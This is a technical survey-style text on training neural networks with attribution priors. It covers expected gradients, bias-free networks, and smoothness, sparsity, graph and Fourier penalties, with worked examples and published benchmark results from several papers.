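*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) measured how much computation this takes on a small network that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. With ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Liu and Avci added the penalty λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², where aᵢ is the integrated-gradients attribution of word i and tᵢ is its target value, and set the target to zero for a list of identity terms. The two sentences then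 scored 0.141 and 0.144, and accuracy on real comments stayed at about 96%.

Liu and Avci's model took 1 minute to train normally. With the penalty, training took 6 minutes when they averaged over 10 points and 30 minutes when they averaged over 50. Each point therefore added about half the time of ordinary training, even though they saved some computation by not passing the penalty's gradient back to the word vectors.

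Using fewer points saves time but makes the average less accurate. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) found in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that AlexNet, an older image network, needs about 128 points. At the rate Liu and Avci measured, using 128 points would turn one day of training into more than two months.

### The choice of reference

Integrated gradients give no attribution to a feature that equals its reference value, because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is then zero. With a black image as the reference, black pixels get no attribution even if they form the object that the model recognises, as Erion and colleagues show on ImageNet photographs. A white reference causes the same problem for white pixels.

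The choice of reference can matter a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients had a faithfulness score of 0.16 with an all-zero reference, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

No single reference is best for every model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve references for a variant of the method. On one quality measure, uniform random noise scored higher than the zero reference for EVA-02 (0.618 versus 0.591) but lower for ResNet101 (0.455 versus 0.489).

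### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues avoid choosing a reference by averaging integrated gradients over references x′ drawn from the training data D:

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ ∼ D of [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα].

This looks even more expensive, because it needs a separate integral for every reference. However, an integral from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over a random α drawn uniformly from that range. The two averages therefore combine into one:

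EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ ∼ D, α ∼ U(0, 1) of [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

To estimate it, a program picks a random training example x′ and a random α, computes one gradient at the point between x′ and x, and multiplies it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. It can repeat this k times and take the mean. The estimate is correct on average for any k, including k = 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = min(x, 1). Its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Integrated gradients from a reference of 0 give 2 × ½ = 1, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. If the data contain the references 0 and 2 in equal numbers, the expected gradient is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, because the path from 2 to 2 has no length and gives an attribution of 0.

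Completeness still holds, but the attributions now add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the references. In the example, f(2) = 1 and the average of f(0) and f(2) is 0.5, so the attributions add up to 0.5.

Expected gradients explain how an input differs from typical data. A black pixel can get credit if other images are brighter at that position, but a feature with the same value in every example gets none.

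Researchers have since proposed other ways to handle the reference. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives more weight to references with higher fitness scores. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the model's output instead of its input, as the point where the predicted class probabilities are as even as possible. Both methods were designed to explain models that have already been trained.

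### One draw per training example

A single draw is very noisy. With 0 as the reference, the estimate in the example is 2 if α is below ½ and 0 if it is above, which averages to the correct value of 1. When either reference can be drawn, the estimate is 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87, which is larger than the attribution. Averaging k draws divides the standard deviation by √k, so 200 draws reduce it to 0.06. On a synthetic dataset, Erion and colleagues found that attributions had nearly settled after 100 to 200 draws.

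Training can work with much noisier estimates, for the same reason that it can work with small batches of data. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel over thousands of steps. Even with k = 1, an epoch uses tens of thousands of references. Erion and colleagues take them from the current batch by shifting it one place, so that each example's neighbour is its reference. This adds one gradient computation per training step and requires no extra data. On the skin-lesion task, they found that it took nearly the same time and memory as the original gradient penalty.

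The noise does not cancel completely, because most penalties are squares or absolute values. For an estimate φ̂ of an attribution φ,

E[φ̂²] = φ² + Var(φ̂).

In the example, φ² is 0.25, but the square of a single draw averages 1 because the variance adds 0.75. Averaging ten draws before squaring reduces the excess to 0.075.

When the penalty targets a shortcut, this excess does little harm, because it disappears once the model ignores the feature and every draw is zero. It can even help, because it also penalises a model whose slope is positive on one part of the path and negative on another. Those slopes would cancel in the exact attribution.

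Random draws also test the model at points between training examples. If a model uses a shortcut feature z through the function 3z² − 2z³, an input-gradient penalty doesn't detect it, because the slope is zero at both z = 0 and z = 1. But the expected gradient at z = 1 is 0.5 if half the examples contain the shortcut.

The noise is more of a problem for penalties that compare features with each other. Two pixels with equal attributions can get different estimates from the same draw, so the penalty stays above zero even for a model that satisfies the prior exactly. Erion and colleagues used one draw per example for images, but 10 for predicting responses to cancer drugs and 100 for predicting patients' survival.

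### What the benchmarks measure

Erion and colleagues compared attribution methods on 18 tests from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). Each test ranks the features by attribution, removes them in order and records how the model responds. The tests differ in three ways:

- They either keep the top-ranked features longest or remove them first.
- They rank features by positive, negative or absolute attribution. The absolute versions record accuracy, and the others record the model's output.
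- They replace a removed feature with its mean, a resampled value or an imputed value.

The data had 60 normally distributed features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features. The table averages the published scores over the three kinds of replacement. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Random |
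|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | 3.83 | 3.77 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Keep negative | 3.68 | 3.61 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Keep absolute | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Remove positive | 3.57 | 3.47 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Remove negative | 3.76 | 3.66 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Remove absolute | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Expected gradients scored highest on 17 of the 18 tests and lost the other to integrated gradients by 0.001. Most of its margins over integrated gradients are about 2%. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but their calculation treats the tests as independent when all 18 use the same data and overlap heavily. All three kinds of replacement also fill in typical values, which is close to the comparison that expected gradients makes by design.

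The plain gradient's near-random scores on the signed tests probably have little to do with saturation, since the label is linear. A feature with a positive weight lowers the output when its value is below average, but its gradient is positive either way. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's deviation from its mean would correct this, but the comparison does not include that method. The benchmarks show that expected gradients rank features well on simple data, but not how much training with them improves a model.

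### Networks without bias terms

Hesse and colleagues make the network nonnegatively homogeneous so that a single gradient gives the exact integrated gradients. Nonnegative homogeneity means that F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0, so doubling the input doubles the output.

Write ∂ᵢF(x) for the derivative with respect to feature i, evaluated at x. Differentiating both sides of F(αx) = αF(x) with respect to xᵢ gives

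α ∂ᵢF(αx) = α ∂ᵢF(x).

Dividing by α shows that the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to x, apart from zero itself, which doesn't affect the integral. Its average along that line is therefore just the gradient at x. With zero as the reference,

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αx) dα = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x).

The function min(x₁, x₂) is homogeneous. At (1, 3) its gradient is (1, 0), so input times gradient assigns the whole output to x₁, as integrated gradients do.

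Many standard layers already scale in this way, including multiplication by a weight matrix, ReLUs, and average and max pooling. Most layers also add a constant to their result, called the bias, which does not scale, so Hesse and colleagues remove it from every layer. The final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, does not scale either, so the attributions explain the raw scores.

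Without biases, a network's output can't level off along a line from zero, so the saturation problem disappears. The network also can't represent some functions, such as min(x, 1), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and needs both constants.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They also measured the average relative difference between input times gradient and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

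| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The formula works as expected from its derivation. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. That is fair for VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.4% to 8.9%.

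Hesse and colleagues then repeated Erion and colleagues' survival task, which uses 118 medical features and only 100 training patients, with a penalty that encourages the model to rely on few features. Across 200 random samples of patients, their method predicted survival better on average than any other that uses one gradient per example, including expected gradients with a single draw. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match it and did slightly better with more. This supports the view that better attributions make a penalty more effective, and shows that one draw is not always enough. But Hesse and colleagues did not retune λ for the larger numbers of draws, so 32 may be an overestimate.

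Hesse and colleagues' best-known comparison of computing time and memory uses ResNet-50 on ImageNet with two images per batch. A training step took 1.12 seconds and 14.57 GB of memory with 32 draws of expected gradients. With their method it took 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB, about 130 times less time and 3.5 times less memory. Computing 32 gradients per example instead of one accounts for only a factor of 32 in time, so the rest must come from the implementation or the hardware. They took the number of draws from the survival task and did not test whether ImageNet needs as many. With a single draw, both methods compute one gradient per example.

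### Limits of a zero reference

The method's speed depends on using zero as the reference, and zero is not always a neutral value. If a patient record uses 1 for a symptom and 0 for its absence, the absence never gets any attribution, even when it is the main reason for a diagnosis. More generally, features close to zero tend to get low scores. The meaning of zero also depends on how the developer prepares the data. After the usual normalisation, a zero pixel has the average colour instead of black.

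A developer can choose another fixed reference by subtracting it from every input before training, but the network then keeps that reference permanently. Expected gradients average over many references, which is not possible with a single gradient.

The method also excludes many current architectures. Transformers, which include most language models, contain attention and normalisation layers whose outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs.

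### Later ways to save computation

Rao and colleagues trained a bias-free ResNet-50 with integrated gradients on everyday photographs with bounding boxes. With the Energy loss, 62.3% of the positive attribution fell inside the boxes, at an F1 score of 68.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50, trained with input times gradient, reached 55.8% at nearly the same F1 score.

B-cos networks did better still, with 71.7% inside the boxes and an F1 score of 79.4%. Each layer of a B-cos network multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. The whole network therefore reduces to one matrix per image, and each pixel's contribution is its term in the product of that matrix and the image. The architecture and the attribution method both differ, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the improvement.

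Rao and colleagues also saved time by penalising B-cos attributions at an intermediate layer. Training ran 1.7 times as fast as with a penalty at the input, and the pixel-level attributions improved about as much.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) likewise builds attributions into the architecture. These attributions are based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Training can penalise the attributions directly, for instance to make them sparse.

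It is also possible to keep the gradient penalty and avoid differentiating twice, as in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019). If d is the direction of the gradient of the loss ℓ at x, the length of that gradient is approximately

[ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)] / h

for a small step h. One backward pass finds d, and a second differentiates this expression with respect to the parameters. This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The penalty is still an ordinary gradient penalty, so it does nothing about saturation.

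*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* computes attributions without input gradients. It divides each image into 16 regions and searches for a small set that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. The penalty depends only on the model's outputs for different sets of regions, so ordinary backpropagation can handle it.

Training ViT-B, an image transformer, for one epoch on ImageNet took 2.6 hours and 33.7 GB of memory without a penalty. A penalty on gradient-based heatmaps raised this to 5.4 hours and 64.2 GB. The search-based method also took 5.4 hours but used only 38.9 GB. It keeps the time that low by applying its penalty at only one training step in 20 and evaluating only four candidate regions at a time.

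## Priors on the overall pattern of attributions

A mask requires someone to decide, feature by feature, what a model should ignore. For many tasks nobody knows this, but people still have expectations about the overall pattern. Neighbouring pixels should probably matter about equally, and so should genes that work together. A forecast of a patient's survival should perhaps depend on a few measurements instead of a hundred. Erion and colleagues wrote these three expectations as penalties on expected gradients, without setting a target for any single feature.

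Training with a prior on the overall pattern of attributions tends to produce that pattern whether or not it is true of the task. If a network was trained to have smooth attribution maps, their smoothness is not evidence that the prior was right. Evidence for the prior has to come from something the penalty does not measure, such as accuracy on new patients or agreement with the known position of a binding site in DNA.

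### Three penalties

For images, Erion and colleagues use total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

Ω_pixel = Σ |φ(i+1, j) − φ(i, j)| + |φ(i, j+1) − φ(i, j)|.

Here φ(i, j) is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels and training images. A row of six pixels with attributions (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) has a total variation of 2, while (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) has 4. A network can halve every attribution, and therefore the penalty, by halving its class scores, which leaves their order unchanged. The method prevents this by dividing each map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

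For genes, the penalty is

Ω_graph = Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀLφ̄,

where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i over the data, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each gene's total link strength on the diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ elsewhere. Because of the square, one jump of 1 between linked genes contributes 1, while ten steps of 0.1 contribute only 0.1 in total. Total variation is 1 in both cases, so it tolerates the sharp edge of an object in a photograph.

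The sparsity penalty uses the Gini coefficient G, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

Ω_sparse = −Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ) = −2G(φ̄),

where p is the number of features. Suppose that four features have average attributions of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The differences between the six pairs add up to 1, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the penalty is −2/(4 × 1) = −0.5. For (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), three pairs differ by 0.6 and the penalty is −3.6/4 = −0.9. Training minimises the penalty and so favours the more unequal attributions.

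The usual way to encourage sparsity is an L1 penalty, which sums the attributions' absolute values. This penalty is 1 for both sets of attributions and would be 0.4 for four equal attributions of 0.1. The Gini coefficient depends only on the attributions' proportions, so shrinking them all by the same factor does not improve it.

### Smooth attributions and noisy images

To test the smoothness prior, Erion and colleagues added Gaussian noise to test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They trained five networks with each method. They chose the λ that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy on clean images within 1% of the ordinary network's for MNIST and within 10% for CIFAR-10.

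On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, roughly doubling the error rate, but the networks were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones at high noise levels. Penalising the total variation of plain gradients did not have this effect.

Erion and colleagues also ran the test on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1%. The chosen λ was ten times smaller, and clean accuracy hardly changed, at 0.925 against 0.930. Robustness improved only slightly, as it did with plain gradients. Most of the gain in robustness therefore required a loss of accuracy, and expected gradients outperformed plain gradients only under the looser limit.

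On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.4%, but it is unclear how much expected gradients helped. Erion and colleagues write in the supplement to their preprint that penalising plain gradients worked similarly, but they report a much larger benefit from expected gradients in the journal article.

This test of robustness to noise checks how the network behaves, not just how its attributions look. But the test favours the prior, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, and a network that combines them averages out noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. The result does not show that the network would cope with other changes, such as a new background.

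Erion and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG16 on ImageNet with the smoothness penalty. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after another quarter of an epoch with λ doubled. The maps looked clearer even when they computed them with integrated gradients or plain gradients, which they had not penalised. This suggests that the network itself had changed, although they judged the maps by eye.

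### Related genes and the response to cancer drugs

Erion and colleagues tested the graph prior on data covering 145 drugs and 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The network took a patient's gene activity and a drug's identity as input and predicted the drug concentration that would kill half of the tumour cells. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The links between genes came from HumanBase, a database of tissue-specific gene interactions.

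They first trained the network normally and then continued for five epochs with the penalty. To find out what caused any improvement, they compared several variants with the ordinary network, retraining each ten times:

| Variant | Change in accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|
| Graph prior | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Graph prior with randomly placed links | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
| Squared penalty on all attributions | Not significant (p = 0.12) |
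| Extra epochs without a penalty | Not significant (p = 0.76) |
| Graph prior applied to plain gradients | Not significant |

The random graph is the most useful control because it had as many links as the real one but no biological information. If tying genes together in any pattern were enough to improve prediction, the random graph would have improved it too. The squared penalty tests whether the improvement came from shrinking the attributions, since the graph penalty, unlike the other two, can be small simply because all attributions are small. Shrinking them did not significantly improve prediction.

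These comparisons support the claim that the biological links helped, but the gain was small. The published R² values (the share of variation in drug response a model explains) range from roughly 0.34 to 0.40. The reported tests also compare each variant with the ordinary network, not the real graph directly with the random one.

Erion and colleagues also looked at which genes had the largest attributions. With the prior, these genes were significantly concentrated in about 155 known groups, such as biological pathways, compared with 2 under ordinary training. They describe this result as expected. It is weaker evidence because the penalty spreads attribution among linked genes, which often belong to the same pathway.

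### Sparsity with few patients

Erion and colleagues tested the sparsity prior on networks that predicted who would be alive ten years later, using data from a health survey of 13,000 people. They trained on 200 random samples of 100 patients each. For each sample, they chose λ with another 100 patients and tested on all the rest. Hesse and colleagues later repeated this survival task.

The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. The sparsity prior had the highest average among the main methods. An L1 penalty on all the network's weights was second, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.00003).

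The Gini penalty and expected gradients both contributed to the method's accuracy. Networks trained with an L1 penalty on expected gradients predicted survival less accurately, as did those trained with a Gini penalty on plain gradients. Networks trained with the full method were also the sparsest, but this adds little evidence because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity with the same Gini coefficient that training had optimised. The improved predictions are better evidence that relying on few features suits this task, at least when data are scarce.

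The Gini penalty applies to averages over all patients, so it favours a model that uses the same few features for everyone. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, penalises each prediction separately. The attributions are SHAP values, which are estimates of Shapley values, and the penalty is their entropy after normalisation:

H = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ,

where qₖ is feature k's share of the total attribution. With natural logarithms, H is 1.28 for the shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.94 for (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each prediction can thus rely on a few features without all of them relying on the same few. A companion penalty discourages differences in SHAP values between similar inputs. Saadallah began with models built from decision trees and reports better generalisation on benchmark datasets.

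Sparse attributions are not always desirable. *Shapley Explanation Networks* also proposes a penalty on the largest Shapley value, which spreads importance over many features. It gives the example of a security system in which an attacker might tamper with any one sensor. On the same data, this penalty and a sparsity penalty would push a model in nearly opposite directions, and each would produce the attribution pattern it favours.

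### Motifs in DNA

Certain proteins control genes by binding to short patterns in DNA called motifs, usually 6 to 20 letters long. A neural network can learn to predict whether a protein will bind to a DNA sequence, and biologists then use the network's attributions to find the motifs. But the attributions are often noisy and change when training starts from different random weights.

In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) tried the smoothness and sparsity priors on this problem, using the protein SPI1. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the attributions picked out the regions where the protein was known to bind. Ordinary training scored 0.595, the smoothness prior 0.616 and the sparsity prior 0.619. But the smoothness prior made predictions significantly worse than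 using no prior. When they tuned λ for better predictions, the scores fell to 0.601 and 0.597, barely above ordinary training.

A false prior can penalise a network for finding the right features. A motif whose letters each have an attribution of 1, surrounded by zeros, adds 2 to the total variation. Five such motifs add 10, so the smoothness penalty discourages the network from finding them. The sparsity penalty is lowest when a single letter has all the attribution. Attribution maps that satisfied either prior would not have revealed that it was false. The problem showed up only in the predictions.

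Tseng and colleagues designed a prior that better fits what biologists know. It uses the Fourier transform, which breaks the attributions along a sequence into waves. Let m̂ᵢ be the relative size of the wave that completes i cycles over the sequence, scaled so that all the m̂ᵢ add up to 1. The penalty is

1 − Σᵢ wᵢm̂ᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 for i ≤ T and wᵢ = 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2) for i > T.

Waves up to the cutoff T are not penalised. The penalty would be 0.5 if the attributions consisted entirely of the next wave, and 0.72 if they consisted entirely of the wave 100 places above the cutoff. Tseng and colleagues set T by assuming that no motif is shorter than six or seven letters. In a sequence of 1,000 letters, a wave that repeats every seven letters completes about 143 cycles. Several motifs can have high attributions without raising the penalty, as long as the attributions change fairly gradually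 at the motifs' edges.

Training penalised the networks' input gradients, but the evaluation used DeepSHAP, which attributes the output by comparing a sequence with shuffled copies of it. The improvements therefore extend to an attribution method that training did not penalise. The table shows one example of each kind of result.

| Measure | No prior | Fourier prior |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on planted motifs in simulated DNA | 0.218 | 0.659 |
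| Share of attribution on independently measured binding sites (Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2) | 0.689 | 0.787 |
| Similarity of attributions between random starts (open DNA in leukaemia cells) | 121 | 198 |
| Test accuracy (GATA2) | 85.5% | 86.2% |

After training with the prior, an automatic search of the attributions for the protein Nanog found two known motifs, ATCAA and GGAAAT, that it missed after ordinary training. The simulated DNA and the independent binding experiment give the best evidence, because the penalty contains no information about where the motifs are. Tseng and colleagues also report fewer high-frequency waves, but that only confirms that the penalty worked as designed.

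The prior also made networks rely less on the overall proportion of the letters G and C. A network that uses this proportion gives G and C positive attributions and A and T negative ones, so its attributions switch sign every few letters, which the penalty discourages. The proportion helps to predict binding but distracts from the motifs that biologists want to find, so the prior reflects their goal as much as a fact about DNA.

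Better predictions did not always come with better attributions. Weight decay improved predictions for SPI1 more than the Fourier prior did, but it lowered the score for finding binding regions to 0.585, below that of ordinary training. NeurIPS reviewers asked Tseng and colleagues to be open about the Fourier prior's disadvantage in prediction and objected that they had not tried the two penalties together. They also warned that the cutoff might suppress real patterns shorter than seven letters. Another reviewer noted that the method applies its penalty only to sequences where the protein binds, so it needs data with binding labels.

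### Learning the prior from facts about the features

The graph prior assumes that linked genes matter equally. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, instead let training discover which kinds of genes matter. They describe each gene by a few facts, called meta-features, such as whether it regulates other genes. A small prior network g estimates the gene's importance from these facts while the main network f learns the task. Together the two networks minimise

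(1/n) Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖Φ(f, x) − G(M)‖₁.

M is the table of meta-features, G(M) is the list of importances that g assigns to the genes, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. Training alternates between one step for f and one for g. If genes with many links prove useful for prediction, g learns to assign them high importance, and the penalty then encourages f to use other genes with many links. Because g receives only four or five meta-features for each gene, it cannot easily reproduce every chance variation in f's attributions.

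Weinberger and colleagues tested the method on two medical tasks. One was to predict the level of amyloid-β, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The other was to predict the response of 217 leukaemia patients to the drug dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard error over five splits of the data.

| Training | Amyloid-β | Dasatinib |
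|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Meta-features as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Learned prior, random meta-features | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Learned prior, real meta-features | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

The random meta-features serve the same purpose as the random graph. They gave no clear benefit, which suggests that the improvement came from the real facts about genes. But the error ranges overlap, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out when asking for a statistical test. The overlap may exaggerate the uncertainty, since a split that is hard for one method is probably hard for all of them. Comparing the methods within each split would have resolved this.

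Another reviewer for NeurIPS objected that the method has a single list of importances for all patients. If three genes drive a disease in most patients and a fourth drives it in a few, the penalty discourages the network from using the fourth. Average error could still fall, so a researcher who used the method to search for disease genes might not notice that the fourth gene was missing.

Weinberger and colleagues examined what the prior network had learned about leukaemia. The genes it rated most important were mostly ones whose activity is connected with that of many others, and its top 200 genes were concentrated in several pathways already linked to the disease. The top genes from a prior network trained on random meta-features showed no such concentration. The first network's results agree with existing biology, but the researchers had picked its meta-features because they expected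 them to matter.

### Word importance from a language model

For text, a large language model can supply the prior. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses Llama-3-8B to score the words of each training sentence, then trains a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to give similar attributions. Every feature again has a target, but no person has to set it.

The task is to recognise what a user wants, for instance to set an alarm or to check one. Standard attribution methods such as LIME tend to highlight "alarm", which does not distinguish the two requests. The new method therefore gives Llama the full list of possible requests along with the sentence. It then fits a linear model to copies of the sentence with random words removed, as LIME does. The word scores α minimise

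Σᵢ (zᵢ − αᵀmᵢ)² + λ‖α‖², with zᵢ = −1/log pᵢ,

where mᵢ records which words were present and pᵢ is the probability that Llama assigned to the correct answer. The transformation gives great weight to near-certain answers. As p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, z falls from 99.5 to 9.5, whereas a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers z only from 1.4 to 0.4.

The hybrid version combines these scores with LIME scores from Llama and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa model trained in the usual way. On Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, it had these effects:

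| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on misleading sentences | Fall in confidence without the top words | Fall in confidence with only the top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 70.3% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Prior from RoBERTa's own integrated gradients | 93.0% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 32.8% |
| Hybrid prior | 93.5% | 85.0% | 68.2% | 24.0% |

The last two columns are erasure tests of faithfulness. A larger fall is better when the top words are removed, and a smaller fall is better when only the top words are kept. The hybrid prior improved both measures, which is evidence that its highlights are more faithful as well as plausible-looking.

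RoBERTa's own attributions, without a language model, produced about half of the gain on misleading sentences. These sentences also favour the new method somewhat, because its word scores determined which keywords to insert or replace. The main experiments have no control with randomly assigned word scores, which would show how much the content of the prior matters.

With only five training examples per class, the hybrid prior raised accuracy from 75.6% to 79.1% on HWU64, a set of everyday requests to a digital assistant. On Banking77 in the same setting, it reached 78.6%, slightly less than the 79.1% reached using RoBERTa's own integrated gradients.

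### Constraining the average response

Scientists sometimes know more than which features matter. They may know the shape of a feature's effect, for example that the output should rise and fall like a sine wave. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, add this kind of knowledge to training. Partial dependence is the model's average output when chosen features are held at fixed values and the others vary as they do in the data:

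PD(xₖ) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xₖ, x₋ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾).

To compute a model's partial dependence on a feature xₖ, a program sets xₖ to the same value in every training example, leaves the other features x₋ₖ unchanged and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for different values of xₖ gives a curve that describes the model as a whole instead of one prediction. The training loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times the squared difference between this curve and the one the user expects. If the user knows only the general shape of the expected curve, training also estimates its parameters.

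One of their tests uses artificial data from the formula

y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise,

with five further features that have no effect. All features are uniform between 0 and 1, so the last three terms before the noise average about 9.2, and the correct partial dependence on x₀ and x₁ is 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 9.2. Claes and colleagues trained networks on 300, 150 and 50 examples. The constraint reduced prediction error at every size.

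The constraint worked best when applied at evenly spaced values of x₀ and x₁, including values that were rare in the training data. With 50 examples, enforcing just the shape of the curve everywhere was more useful than enforcing the exact curve at the training points alone. The constraint also reduced the damage when the test data included examples with x₀ above 0.75 but the training data did not.

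Prediction error on new data is a real check on the method, but in this test the prior was true by construction, so the results show how much a correct prior can help when data are scarce.

Because partial dependence is an average, a model can match the expected curve exactly and still respond wrongly to a feature on every input. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is equally often 1 and −1, the two cases cancel and the partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, yet changing x₁ changes every individual prediction.

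## Training models that a local linear explanation fits well

The main penalty in ExpO (explanation-based optimisation), the method of Plumb and colleagues, depends only on how badly a linear explanation fits the model near each training example. So ExpO needs no prior knowledge of which features should matter or what pattern their attributions should form.

### The fidelity penalty

Running LIME at every training step could be too slow, and an explainer's procedure may not be differentiable, so ExpO uses a simpler fit. For each training example x, the program does the following:

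1. It draws m random points x′₁, …, x′ₘ from a neighbourhood of x.
2. It computes the model's output f(x′ⱼ) at each point.
3. It finds the linear function g with the smallest squared error on these points.
4. It adds λ times the remaining error, (1/m) Σⱼ (f(x′ⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ))², to the prediction loss.

For example, sampling f(x) = x² at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, around x = 1, gives outputs of 0.25, 1 and 2.25. The least-squares line is 2x − 5/6, which gives about 0.17, 1.17 and 2.17. The model differs from the line by 1/12, −1/6 and 1/12, so the mean squared residual is about 0.0139. Forcing the line through the origin would raise this to 0.113, so the intercept matters, although the formula in the paper has no separate one.

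Training then differentiates this residual with respect to the model's parameters. The line g also depends on the model's outputs, but least squares chose its coefficients to minimise the residual, so changing them has no first-order effect on it. The derivative with respect to the output at x′ⱼ is therefore (2/m)(f(x′ⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ)). In the example, the three derivatives are 0.056, −0.111 and 0.056. Gradient descent lowers the two outer outputs and raises the middle one, which straightens the curve. If the three outputs could change independently, the best line would stay where it is, with a slope of 2.

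The penalty depends only on outputs, so it avoids the double backpropagation that gradient penalties require.

### Fidelity, slope and stability

A penalty on the input gradient favours flat functions, whereas the fidelity penalty favours linear functions, even steep ones. For example, f(x) = 10x has a residual of zero under the fidelity penalty because a line fits it perfectly.

Plumb and colleagues make the same distinction for the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest slope of a function over a region. ExpO roughly limits the variation in the part of the model that the linear explanation does not capture. For x², that part is x² − 2x + 5/6, whose slope is never steeper than 1 between 0.5 and 1.5. For 10x, it is zero.

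Ordinary penalties on a network's weights did not have the same effect. On a dataset of house prices, LIME's fidelity error was 0.14 with no penalty, 0.13 with an L1 penalty and 0.12 with an L2 penalty. On a wine dataset, both penalties slightly increased the error.

ExpO also has a second penalty, called ExpO-Stability, for inputs such as images. Plumb and colleagues argue that fidelity is the wrong standard for pixels, because a change in one pixel has no meaning that a person could reason about. The stability penalty is meant to make explanations more stable, but it does not compute any. It is the mean of (f(x′ⱼ) − f(x))², so it discourages any change in the output. The two penalties rank the example functions in opposite orders:

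| Function near x = 1 | Largest slope | Fidelity penalty | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 3 | 0.0139 | 0.71 |
| 10x | 10 | 0 | 16.7 |

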